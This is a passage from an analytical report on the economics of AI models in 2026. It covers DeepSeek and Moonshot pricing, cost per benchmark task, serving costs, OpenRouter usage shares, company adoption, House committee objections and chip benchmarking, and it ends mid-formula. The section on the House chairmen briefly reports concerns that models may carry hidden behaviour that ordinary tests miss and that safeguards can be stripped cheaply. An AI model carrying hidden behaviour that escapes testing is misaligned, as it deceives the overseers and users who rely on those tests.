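DeepSeek made its 75 percent discount permanent in May, which forced ByteDance and Tencent to lower their prices, according to *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (Jiang, 2026). At the end of June, DeepSeek told subscribers that it would double its rates during working hours in Beijing. The larger increase came in August, and Mozilla calls it the first rise in the list price of an open model.

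The August price change made V4-Pro's output 2.3 to 4.6 times as expensive as the day before, but the new peak rate was only 14 percent above the launch price. Peak rates apply seven hours a day from Monday to Friday, or 35 of the 168 hours in a week. A customer who uses the model evenly around the clock now pays an average of $2.39 for output, 31 percent less than at launch. American customers pay even less on average, since the peak hours fall outside their working day.

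Cached input rose most in price, by a factor of 6 to 12, and agents use a lot of it. For example, an agent might use 10 million input tokens, 90 percent of them cached, and 100,000 output tokens on one job. On V4-Pro, that job cost $0.55 before the increase and $2.11 in peak hours afterwards, compared with $2.22 at launch. The same token counts would cost $4.80 on K3.1 Pro.

DeepSeek raised prices in the middle of a price war. It said it wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably", according to *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026). DeepSeek (2026) presented the cheaper off-peak rate as a way to make scheduling more flexible. A service needs enough chips for its busiest hour, but many of them are underused at night, so it can serve more tokens with the same hardware if some customers wait. If this explains the increase, it suggests that DeepSeek was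 short of chips. Rai adds that DeepSeek was raising money and preparing to sell shares to the public, so it may also have raised prices to bring in more revenue.

### The same test suite at different prices

A job's cost depends on how many tokens of each kind the model uses:

$$\text{cost} = p_{\text{in}} N_{\text{in}} + p_{\text{cache}} N_{\text{cache}} + p_{\text{out}} N_{\text{out}}$$

Here $p$ is a price and $N$ a number of tokens. The three numbers vary between models even when the job is the same. Artificial Analysis measures the effect by adding up what each model costs to run through its whole Intelligence Index. Taboga gives the results for July 2026:

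| Model | Output price | Cost of the suite | Output speed (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25.00 | $3,753 | 58 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 | $6.00 | $640 | 52 |

K3 was 29 percent cheaper to run than GPT-5.6 Sol, although its input price was 40 percent lower and its output price 50 percent lower. Extra tokens account for the difference. K3 wrote about 132 million tokens of output, which cost $1,980 at $15 per million. The remaining $457 paid for input. At GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, the same tokens would have cost

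$$\$1{,}980 \times \tfrac{30}{15} + \$457 \times \tfrac{5}{3} \approx \$4{,}722$$

GPT-5.6 Sol actually cost $3,443, so K3 used about 37 percent more tokens, weighted by price. This assumes that OpenAI discounts cached input about as much as Moonshot does. The comparison with Anthropic's models is simpler because each model's input and output prices differ from K3's by the same factor. K3 used about 8 percent more tokens than Opus 4.8 and 44 percent more than Fable 5.

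K3's discount to GPT-5.6 Sol shrinks further if long tasks count for more. The cost of the whole suite depends heavily on which tests have the most questions. Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes a weighted average:

$$\text{cost per task} = \sum_i w_i \frac{C_i}{n_i}$$

$C_i$ is the cost of test $i$, $n_i$ is its number of tasks and $w_i$ is its weight in the index. By this measure, K3 cost $0.94 per task, only 10 percent less than GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04. But its discount to Opus 4.8, which cost $1.80, grew from 35 percent to 48 percent. K3's discount therefore depends on what kind of work a buyer counts.

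The other leading Chinese models cost less than K3. GLM-5.2 cost $0.32 per task, and V4-Pro cost $0.04 at its discounted price. Willison noted that DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash cost about $0.028 per task before the August price increase, roughly a tenth as much as models with similar scores. At the new peak rates, V4-Pro would still cost less than K3, at between $0.12 and $0.49 per task, depending on how much of the bill was for cached input.

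### Long agent tasks

The posted price is an even worse guide to the cost of long office projects. On AA-Briefcase, the private test of simulated office work, Moonshot AI's K3 averaged $10.57 per task, more than Opus 4.8. It took 83 turns, compared with 67 for Fable 5 and 50 for GPT-5.6 Sol. K2.6 had cost about a tenth as much as K3, but its work was much worse.

K3 generated 120,000 tokens of output per task, which cost $1.80 at its posted price. The other $8.77 was for input, mostly text that the agent resent at every turn. If 90 percent of that input came from the cache, about the rate Moonshot reports for coding, input cost an average of $0.57 per million tokens. K3 would then have processed about 15 million input tokens per task, or 185,000 per turn. Output accounted for 17 percent of the cost per task, compared with 81 percent of the cost of the test suite.

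K3 was also slower, averaging 56 minutes per task, about 2.5 times as long as Fable 5. At 33 tokens a second, generating 120,000 tokens takes about an hour, so text generation accounts for almost all of that time.

### What the cheaper K3.1 Pro costs

Moonshot cut all three of its token prices by a third for K3.1 Pro, but a finished task did not get cheaper. On version 4.3.2 of its index, Artificial Analysis puts the new model at $2.11 per task. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs Kimi K3* gives $2.00 for K3 on the same version. (Both are well above July's $0.94, probably because this version includes AA-Briefcase and other long jobs.) The implied increase in tokens is

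$$\frac{2.11}{2.00} \times \frac{3}{2} \approx 1.58$$

K3.1 Pro therefore used about 58 percent more tokens per task, weighted by price. It has the same architecture as K3 and needs the same arithmetic per token, so the computing per task probably rose by a similar proportion. Customers got 11 more index points for about the same money. An investor who saw only the price cut might have concluded that the computing per task had fallen.

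송 (2026), in *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴*, reports that K3.1 Pro was 2.8 times cheaper per task than Opus 5.5, the best closed model of the time, although its tokens were only two times cheaper. Opus 5.5 must have used more tokens or incurred other charges, such as fees for writing to the cache, which Artificial Analysis includes in its total. K3.1 Pro still used more output tokens than is typical, at 150 million against a median of 87 million.

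That advantage lasted until mid-November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. These two, rather than Moonshot AI's models, then made up most of Artificial Analysis' cost frontier, the set of models for which no other model scores at least as well for less money per task. At most levels of ability, the cheapest model per task was now a closed American one.

K3.1 Pro is also faster than K3, at 77 tokens a second, close to the average of 81 for comparable models. Moonshot sells a Highspeed version at twice the price for uncached input and output and the same price for cached input, as Franzen explains. Highspeed finished a task in 17.4 minutes on version 5.0.1 of the index, compared with 38.9 for the standard version, according to Artificial Analysis. The agent job with 10 million input tokens would cost $7.80 on Highspeed, 63 percent more than the standard $4.80, for slightly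 more than double the speed.

### V4-Pro against a small American model

CAISI compared costs differently. It looked for an American model that was about as good as V4-Pro and not much more expensive per token, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. It then compared the cost of using each model on tasks that both had solved. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 percent more.

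The price list helps explain that range. At launch, V4-Pro's uncached input cost 2.3 times as much as GPT-5.4 mini's, while its output cost 23 percent less and its cached input 81 percent less. Even if both models had used the same number of tokens, V4-Pro could have been cheaper on one test and more expensive on another, depending on the share of uncached input.

Counting only the tasks that both models solve keeps cheap failures from making a model look less expensive, but it also leaves out what customers pay for failed attempts. CAISI's method couldn't yet handle partial scores, so CAISI had to exclude PortBench. It also had to exclude ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini.

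The finding went out of date within weeks, when the May cut reduced each of V4-Pro's three prices to a quarter of the rate CAISI had used. If token use and OpenAI's price had stayed the same, V4-Pro would have been 65 to 88 percent cheaper than OpenAI's model on every test. The August increase then raised V4-Pro's peak output price above its launch level. Evaluations like this should always state the prices they use and the date of those prices, as CAISI's does.

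### What other hosts charge

A posted price doesn't show whether the lab covers its costs. Outsiders can only guess for a closed model, but for an open one they can look at what other companies charge to run the same weights. These companies have no training costs to recover but need to at least cover their hardware, so their price is a rough ceiling on the cost of serving the model, assuming they aren't selling at a loss.

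In May 2025 Zhou and colleagues compared companies offering R1 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends requests to many providers. Several charged about as much as DeepSeek but returned the first token sooner. Lambda, an American cloud company, and Nebius, a European one, offered more than 2.5 times as much context (the amount of text a model can take in at once) at the same price. Microsoft charged 2.5 times as much as DeepSeek and responded 25 seconds sooner. DeepSeek's price was therefore unremarkable for a slow service with a short context.

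Slow service is cheap because of batching. To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and it can use one reading for many conversations at once. A larger batch lowers the cost per user but makes each user wait longer. Zhou and colleagues argue that DeepSeek chose very large batches to keep as many chips as possible for research. In their view, a price per million tokens depends on choices about waiting time, speed and context, and is hard to interpret without knowing them.

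For V4-Pro, the evidence from other hosts is less clear. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* lists $3.48 for real-time output, the same as DeepSeek's launch price, and $2.20 for customers willing to wait up to 24 hours. SiliconFlow's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* also lists $3.48, which SiliconFlow was still charging in June, when DeepSeek charged $0.87. Either SiliconFlow could not match DeepSeek's price cut without losing money, or it had customers who would pay more.

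After August, Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* lists output at $3.96 per million tokens in real time and $1.98 with a 24-hour wait, the same as DeepSeek's peak and off-peak rates. A host that copies the developer's price gives no independent evidence of its own costs. The $1.98 rate still suggests that serving V4-Pro costs less than about $2 per million output tokens, but it doesn't show whether DeepSeek made money at $0.87.

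### DeepSeek's 545 percent

DeepSeek published figures for its own costs at about the end of February 2025. The Decoder's *Deepseek's language models could deliver massive profits even priced far below OpenAI* gives the details. In 24 hours, V3 and R1 processed 608 billion tokens of input, 56.3 percent of them from the cache, and generated 168 billion tokens of output. This took an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight H800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the daily cost was

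$$226.75 \times 8 \times 24 \times \$2 = \$87{,}072$$

At R1's full prices, including $0.14 per million for cached input, the same tokens would have brought in

$$342{,}304 \times \$0.14 + 265{,}696 \times \$0.55 + 168{,}000 \times \$2.19 \approx \$562{,}000$$

with the token counts in millions. The profit of about $475,000 is 545 percent of the cost. News reports often called this a profit margin, but a margin is normally a share of revenue, and on that basis it was 85 percent.

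The $562,000 that day was theoretical revenue. DeepSeek warned that its "actual revenue is substantially lower", Baptista reported for Reuters, because V3 cost less than R1, the app and website were free, and developers got a discount at off-peak hours. DeepSeek needed to collect 15.5 percent of the theoretical revenue to pay for the chips. If its customers had paid half of R1's rates on average, it would have covered that cost by selling about 31 percent of its tokens and giving away the rest. DeepSeek did not publish the share it actually sold.

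DeepSeek's technical figures are consistent with one another. It reported that a server handled about 73,700 input tokens or 14,800 output tokens per second. At those speeds, a day's input needs 95 servers and a day's output needs 131. The total of 226 is almost exactly the average number of servers DeepSeek reported using. This only checks the arithmetic, since DeepSeek may have calculated the speeds from the totals.

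An outside test gives better support. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes how the team behind SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, ran V3 on 96 rented H100 chips. The team used separate servers for reading prompts and generating text, so that long prompts did not interrupt other users' answers, and spread the experts across many chips. In the closest comparisons, its speed was within 5.6 percent of DeepSeek's published profile for input and 6.6 percent for output. The output result relied partly on simulating a DeepSeek technique that predicts several tokens at a time.

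LMSYS puts the cost of generating output at $0.20 per million tokens, about a fifth of DeepSeek's price for V3. Its eight-chip server generates 22,282 tokens per second, or about 80 million an hour, which implies an hourly cost of $16, or $2 per chip. At the same hourly cost, DeepSeek's average of 14,800 tokens per second works out to $0.30 per million. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, which has the same architecture as V3.

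Both estimates are for busy servers. LMSYS tested input and output processing separately and assumed that neither stage would delay the other. DeepSeek could move chips to research and training at night, so its figure leaves out the idle hours that a company with nothing else to run would have to pay for. If idle time or higher rent doubled the cost, the theoretical markup would fall from 545 percent to 223 percent, and R1's posted price would still have comfortably covered the cost of serving it.

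Serving costs leave out research, training and staff, which cost much more. DeepSeek's service used an average of 1,814 chips, less than 4 percent of the 50,000 that SemiAnalysis believed DeepSeek and its parent could use. Even the theoretical profit is only about $173 million a year, while SemiAnalysis valued the servers at $1.6 billion.

V4-Pro has about 1.3 times as many active parameters as R1. If its serving cost rose in proportion, it would be $0.27 to $0.40 per million output tokens on similar hardware, less than half the discounted price of $0.87. The estimate is crude, because V4-Pro has a different attention design and more parameters to keep in memory. But it suggests DeepSeek could have covered the cost of its chips even at its lowest price, as long as it kept them busy.

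### The subsidy argument

Some American critics attribute low Chinese prices to state support, which includes the subsidies for electricity and model use that Luong describes.

Cheaper electricity can't explain much of the price gap by itself. A server with eight H100 chips draws around 10 kilowatts, or about 1.3 per chip. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for each chip costs about 10 cents an hour, or 5 percent of the chip's $2 rent. Cooling adds something, and Chinese accelerators generally use more electricity for the same work, but halving the power bill would take only a few percent off the cost of a token. Vouchers that pay for customers' use of a model don't lower the posted price, although they may help a lab fill its servers and run larger batches. Cheap loans, land and state-backed investment could matter more, but their effects are harder to measure.

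R1 is the strongest case against subsidy as the main explanation for low prices. Companies outside China offered the same model at similar prices on chips they paid for themselves, and LMSYS ran it at a much lower cost on chips priced at an ordinary rental rate. The same argument fails for V4-Pro between May and August 2026, when DeepSeek charged a quarter of SiliconFlow's price. Greater efficiency, a decision to accept thin profits in a price war, or public money could explain that gap.

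These explanations also overlap. A lab that gives up profit to gain customers keeps its servers busier, which lowers its cost per token and makes it look more efficient. State support can pay for the engineers who make the model cheaper to run, or let investors tolerate losses for longer. Posted prices and hosting tests can't separate these effects, because they give only a rough upper limit on the cost of chip time. Separating them would require accounts showing what DeepSeek earns from its API, what it pays for chips and power, and how much it receives in grants. If its planned share sale goes ahead, the prospectus may include some of those figures.

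## Who uses the models and how rival vendors respond

Low prices raise demand for chips only if they attract enough new work. On OpenRouter, the best-known public record of usage, the four leading American labs' share of tokens fell from 64 percent in January 2025 to 23 percent in July 2026, even though their volume grew nearly fortyfold. Chinese models have taken a great deal of cheap, repetitive work, but American models still appear to bring in more revenue from harder jobs.

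### Tokens on OpenRouter

OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model on its marketplace processes. Taboga uses its data to compare the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with everything else, in trillions of tokens per week:

| Week beginning | All models | Closed models of the four US labs | Everything else | US labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 64% |
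| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 44.81 | 23% |

The American share hardly changed in the year after R1. Nearly all of its decline came in the first half of 2026, when the four labs' volume almost tripled while everyone else's rose nearly sixteenfold.

Total traffic on OpenRouter kept growing, from 127 trillion tokens a week in mid-September (Yicai Global, *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, 2026) to 210 trillion in the week to 22 November (Yicai Global, *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, 2026). Six of the nine most popular models that week were Chinese, and they processed 111 trillion tokens, or 53 percent of all traffic. The other three were American and processed 19 trillion. The remaining 80 trillion tokens went to models outside the top nine, so the American total was probably a good deal higher.

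Much of the Chinese total comes from one family of small, cheap models. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026) reports that two versions of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash together processed about 80 trillion tokens. The earlier V4-Flash needs about an eighth as much computing per token as Kimi K3, so a model's share of tokens is a poor guide to its share of chip use.

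The weekly figures are also volatile. In early December, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* listed the newer V4.1 Flash at 77.8 trillion tokens, down 28 percent. The implied drop of 30 trillion tokens exceeds the combined volume of the three leading American models in November.

### What OpenRouter leaves out

OpenRouter suits developers who shop around on price, because switching models can be as simple as changing a name in a request. A large company is more likely to buy directly from a lab or through its cloud provider. People who pay monthly for ChatGPT or Claude Code don't appear in OpenRouter's data either. Those subscriptions can offer tokens at a large discount, which gives heavy users of American models a good reason to stay off OpenRouter.

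OpenRouter is also small. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. That puts OpenAI's API at about 140 trillion tokens a week in late March, more than double OpenRouter's weekly total in July. Fireworks' volume shows that OpenRouter misses a lot of open-model traffic too.

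eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* cites a Bloomberg estimate that Chinese models handle about 60 percent of the tokens American companies buy through OpenRouter. Their share of those companies' total token use could be very different.

### Tokens and spending

Cheap tokens make up more of the traffic than of the spending. Taboga cites an MIT Sloan article by Brian Eastwood on OpenRouter data from May to September 2025, when closed models had about 80 percent of tokens. They cost around six times as much as open ones, which had reached roughly 90 percent of their performance. (The average prices that Taboga gives, $1.86 and $0.23 per million tokens, actually differ by a factor of eight.) If closed models have a share $s$ of the tokens and cost $r$ times as much per token, then

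$$\text{closed models' share of spending} = \frac{s\,r}{s\,r + (1 - s)}$$

With 80 percent of tokens ($s = 0.8$) and a price per token six times that of open models ($r = 6$), closed models took 96 percent of the spending in 2025. With the American labs' 23 percent of tokens in July 2026 and the same price ratio, closed models would still have taken 64 percent. The price ratio had probably changed by then, so the 64 percent figure is only an illustration.

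Writing software is the largest category in OpenRouter's spending data, with 16.2 percent of the total. According to 陈, Claude Opus 5.5 received 22 percent of spending in that category in November, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1 percent. Opus 5.5 costs twice as much per token, so if both models had a similar mix of input and output, customers bought nearly the same number of tokens from each despite the price difference.

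Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that the OpenRouter marketplace's revenue per token fell about 60 percent as customers shifted to cheaper tokens and Chinese models passed half of usage. Its total revenue still reached an annual rate of $140 million in July. If OpenRouter keeps about 5 percent of what customers spend, they were spending roughly $2.8 billion a year. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion.

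### Downloads, derivatives and scientific papers

Download counts cover some of the private use that OpenRouter misses. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads and American models had 723 million. A year earlier, American models had led by 177 million to 97 million. Chinese models were also the starting point for 70 percent of new derivatives (models made by training an existing one further) in February 2026.

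Almost all of this lead comes from Alibaba's Qwen, which accounts for 942 million of the Chinese downloads. The other Chinese labs together have about 208 million, less than half of the 476 million for Meta's Llama. About three quarters of all downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, many of which can run on a laptop. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how widely larger models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are used.

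Downloads are also an imprecise measure of use. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches a small model each night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a company that copies a model once and serves it to millions of customers adds one. Lambert and Brand acknowledge both problems but find that downloads, derivatives and OpenRouter usage all show the same trend.

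Scientific papers give a better idea of who chooses the models. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles for language models that researchers had used, not just mentioned. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that relied on a single model family, 44 percent used GPT and 22 percent used Qwen. After adjusting for other differences, Dunivin estimates that Chinese open models appeared in 37 percent of such papers with a Chinese institutional affiliation but only 9 percent of those with no visible link to China. The latter group used other open models twice as often as Chinese ones.

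*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) finds a much smaller national divide, with Chinese and American researchers engaging with Chinese open models at similar rates. Much of the difference may arise because the study includes papers that compare many models, and Qwen is now standard in such comparisons. The study also finds that US patents almost never mention Chinese models, although researchers at American companies do. Jin and colleagues suspect that legal and political caution hides some commercial use. Publication delay could be another reason, since patent applications usually become public 18 months after filing and Chinese models became popular only recently.

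### Companies that switched

Lindy, a startup that makes AI assistants for email and calendars, is the most frequently cited example of a company switching to a Chinese model. NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) reports that Lindy was spending more on Anthropic's models than on its payroll of over two dozen people. In June 2026, Lindy moved all its traffic to DeepSeek V4, which its chief executive, Flo Crivello, called ten times cheaper. DeepSeek raised its prices two months later. The off-peak cost of the agent job priced in the previous section roughly doubled, so DeepSeek would have been only about five times cheaper for a customer who bought from it directly and used a similar mix of tokens.

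Comment.io, a startup making document software for programmers and AI agents, stayed with Anthropic and OpenAI. Its chief executive, Jon Gordner, told NPR that a cheaper model wasn't worth two or three extra weeks of fixing its mistakes. He said the American labs' subscriptions were heavily discounted, and that he would reconsider Chinese models if the discounts ended.

Larger companies mostly run the weights themselves or through an American host. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes what three of them told congressional investigators:

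- Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. They help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls.
- DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, which sits inside a larger system, would take six months. It could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.
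- Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot base model. The public learned of this only after an independent developer identified it.

Airbnb and DoorDash have paid nothing to any Chinese developer, so neither company's use shows up in the labs' sales. A well-known customer doesn't necessarily need many chips either, and one busy marketplace for agents matters far more to chip demand than a well-known company's customer-service bot. If each of Airbnb's 330,000 daily exchanges and summaries took 10,000 tokens, a generous estimate, the company would use 3.3 billion tokens a day, about a nine-thousandth of OpenRouter's daily traffic in November.

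### The House chairmen's objections

These company accounts come from a joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare Chinese models with cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. They argue that a model is harder to trace than a radio because anyone can download, adapt and rename it. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to establish an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product.

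DoorDash's evidence supports the comparison with Huawei in only one case out of many. A company depends much less on software it can replace almost immediately than on equipment bolted to thousands of towers. Composer 2 is a better example for the chairmen, because its customers didn't know about the risk and so couldn't judge it.

Running a Chinese model on American servers deals with only some of the security objections. The committees accept that it substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. It does nothing about censorship in the model's answers, which the committees raised with Airbnb in April, or about hidden behaviour that ordinary tests may miss. A model that writes code or operates other software could do harm without contacting its developer.

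The chairmen also warn about attackers, citing breaches at several South Korean financial institutions in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The chairmen add that removing an open model's safeguards costs only a few thousand dollars of computing. This is a serious argument against publishing the weights of very capable models, but keeping American companies from using them would not stop an attacker who has already downloaded one.

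American technology companies, including most US AI labs, argued for open weights in a joint letter that Nvidia led in July, saying that American leadership depends partly on open models that developers everywhere build on. Taboga adds that a blanket ban would deny Western companies cheap models and weaken the pressure on American suppliers to compete. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that a ban is impractical because training a strong model costs little compared with deploying it widely, and another country could always release one. The chairmen and the technology companies agree that one remedy is to develop better American open models.

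### Faster releases, lower prices and American open weights

American labs now replace their models much more quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic releases have come an average of 51 days apart in the agent era, down from 120 days in the reasoning era and 213 before that, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 within days of Kimi K3's launch, and it overtook K3 on the Artificial Analysis index. Taboga finds no public evidence for some commentators' suspicion that American labs keep finished models in reserve for such moments. Competition between OpenAI and Anthropic could by itself explain the faster pace.

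American prices were still rising in mid-2026, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. By October, they had fallen. Output from OpenAI's Sol model cost a third of its July price, although OpenAI had by then added a more capable line, Astra. Claude Opus was a fifth cheaper. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the business-spending company Ramp, told NPR in July that he was pessimistic about Chinese models because he expected American labs to respond competitively, and so far he looks right about prices.

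American companies have also released open-weight models, for different reasons. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, released in August 2025, offer an alternative to Qwen for customers who want to run a model themselves. Nvidia publishes training data and methods for some of its Nemotron models and earns its money from the chips they run on. Amazon, which rents out computing power, released Ergo in December 2026.

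Meta entered this market long before its American rivals but lost its lead quickly. Llama had 37 percent of open-model tokens on OpenRouter in January 2025. A year later it had none of the tokens that Lambert and Brand could count, though their count covered only the ten leading open models. Llama's share of new derivatives fell from 44 percent in August 2024 to 11 percent in February 2026.

The newer American models have done better. Lambert and Brand compare each model's downloads with a target for its size and age. GPT-OSS 120B and Nemotron 3 Super reached 17 to 20 times their targets, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 fell short. In November, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was among the nine most popular models on OpenRouter. Interconnects expects the United States to start slowly regaining ground in open-model adoption in early 2027.

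Some Chinese labs are becoming less open. Alibaba accounts for most downloads of Chinese models, but Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that it had launched its flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights. This suggests that Alibaba will give away smaller models to attract developers and charge for its best one. Moonshot has taken a milder step to earn money from its open model K3, whose licence provides for separate agreements with large sellers.

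### Where the profits go

Cloutier and colleagues describe the worry behind all these responses, which is that models will become a commodity if open ones stay close enough to closed ones at a fraction of the cost. The labs that sell access to their models would then lose the profit margins that help pay for their chips.

Taboga argues that open weights move profits between firms without removing them. Customers buy a working service, which needs, besides the model, a harness, connections to their data, chips to run on, and a supplier who will sign a contract and answer for failures. When one part of such a service becomes cheap, people use more of the whole, and whoever controls a scarce part can still charge for it. Free web-server software, for example, helped create the commercial internet, which brought new customers to companies selling databases and cloud computing. Microsoft, once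 hostile to the free operating system Linux, now earns money by running it for customers.

The fall in the American labs' market share weakens this argument less than it appears to, because their tokens on OpenRouter increased 39-fold between January 2025 and July 2026. Their revenue there would have fallen only if the average price per token had dropped by more than 97 percent, and posted prices fell far less than that. Anthropic's total revenue also grew enormously over the period.

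However, most of that period was a weak test of the American labs' position. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks from which Anthropic made its money. The labs' nearly unchanged share in the year after R1 fits that view. If they are right, the serious test began only in 2026, and the latest figures are less reassuring for the labs. The tokens processed by American models in the weekly rankings fell from 21.8 trillion in mid-September to 19.2 trillion in late November, while total traffic grew by 65 percent. These counts cover only the leading models and change a lot from week to week, so they are at most a hint that American volume on OpenRouter has stopped growing.

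Taboga also pays too little attention to the customers. When Lindy pays a tenth as much for the same work, most of the saving goes to Lindy, not to other AI suppliers. Suppliers as a group gain only if cheaper tokens lead customers to buy enough more to raise total spending, as has happened on OpenRouter. The companies best placed to gain are hosts such as Fireworks and product makers such as Anysphere, which can sell a Chinese model's abilities under their own name.

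The Chinese labs earn surprisingly little from their models. The House committees say that leading labs are sustaining heavy losses with state help, and Meinhardt and colleagues are uncertain whether the labs' business strategies are viable in the long term. Interconnects expects the labs to have trouble raising money before their American rivals do. A shortage of chips can also limit what a lab earns from a popular model, as when Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after K3's launch.

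American labs can keep charging more as long as they have something new to sell. Lambert (2026) argues in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that these labs keep making new, valuable tasks possible, and open models then make those tasks cheap. An investor quoted by Axios expects open models to handle 95 percent of business queries eventually. By the formula above, the other 5 percent would still account for half of all spending if each query cost 19 times as much. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that cheap models can cost up to 50 times less for routine work, so a ratio of 19 is conceivable. But customers will pay that much only for work the cheap model can't do, and a closed model's lead can be short. K3.1 Pro's weights came out 64 days after the closed model it matched on the Progress Index.

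## How chipmakers use Chinese models to rate hardware

Chipmakers increasingly use Chinese models to show what their chips can do. In recent tests, Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, was about two, ten or thirty times as good as GB300, the system it replaces, depending on the test. The results differ this much mainly because the tests require different speeds and measure different things. A sales forecast that uses the wrong figure can be off by a factor of ten.

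### Why the test models are Chinese

Chipmakers can download DeepSeek, Kimi or GLM, tune their software for the model and publish results that rivals and customers can try to repeat, whereas running Claude or GPT on a test machine requires the model owner's cooperation. MLCommons, the industry group behind the MLPerf benchmarks, added DeepSeek-R1 to its inference tests in September 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025). MLCommons also uses DeepSeek-V3 to test training. Its newest suite, MLPerf Endpoints, includes Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and a small Qwen model.

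The other widely used benchmark is SemiAnalysis's InferenceX, formerly called InferenceMAX. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes it as continuous testing across hundreds of chips. SemiAnalysis lists Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's R1, V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash among its test models.

These models also strain memory and the links between chips, because their experts are spread over many chips. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) reports that sending DeepSeek's tokens to the experts and collecting the results took about 36 percent of the total time, even on a machine with very fast links.

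R1 has become a fairly easy test by comparison. In the September 2025 scores listed in Wccftech's *MLPerf v5.1 AI Inference Benchmark Showdown*, a server with eight GB300 chips processed about 6,000 tokens per second per chip in the "offline" test, where the system has all the prompts at the start and no user is waiting for a reply. A rack of 72 chips processed about 5,840 per chip, so its faster links gave it no advantage in this test. A company that sells tightly linked racks therefore has good reason to prefer testing with a model like K3, which has four times as many parameters as R1.

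### Speed per user and speed per chip

Tokens per second per user, or interactivity, measures how quickly one customer receives text. Tokens per second per chip, or throughput, is the total that all customers receive each second divided by the number of chips.

In Huawei's DeepSeek test, each of the Ascend 910C chip's two dies handled 60 conversations at once and produced a token for each conversation every 50 milliseconds. Each user therefore received 20 tokens per second, and the chip's total throughput was 2 × 60 × 20 = 2,400 tokens per second.

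Raising one of these speeds usually lowers the other, because of the batching described in the section on prices. Suppose that generating one token for each of $B$ conversations takes $a + bB$ seconds. Here $a$ is the time for work the whole batch shares, mostly reading the weights, and $b$ is the extra time each conversation adds. The speed per user $s$ and the throughput $X$ are then

$$s = \frac{1}{a + bB}, \qquad X = \frac{B}{a + bB} = \frac{1 - as}{b}$$

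A bigger batch lowers the speed per user, $s$, and raises throughput, $X$. As $s$ approaches its maximum of $1/a$, throughput falls towards zero because the chip spends nearly all its time on shared work for very few users. In real systems, operators can also change how many chips share a model, but the trade-off is just as severe. In one configuration in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed per user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut throughput from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second per chip.

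### From speed to cost

A chip that produces $X$ tokens per second produces $3600X$ in an hour. Dividing its hourly cost by that number, in millions, gives

$$\text{cost per million tokens} = \frac{\text{hourly cost}}{3600X / 1{,}000{,}000}$$

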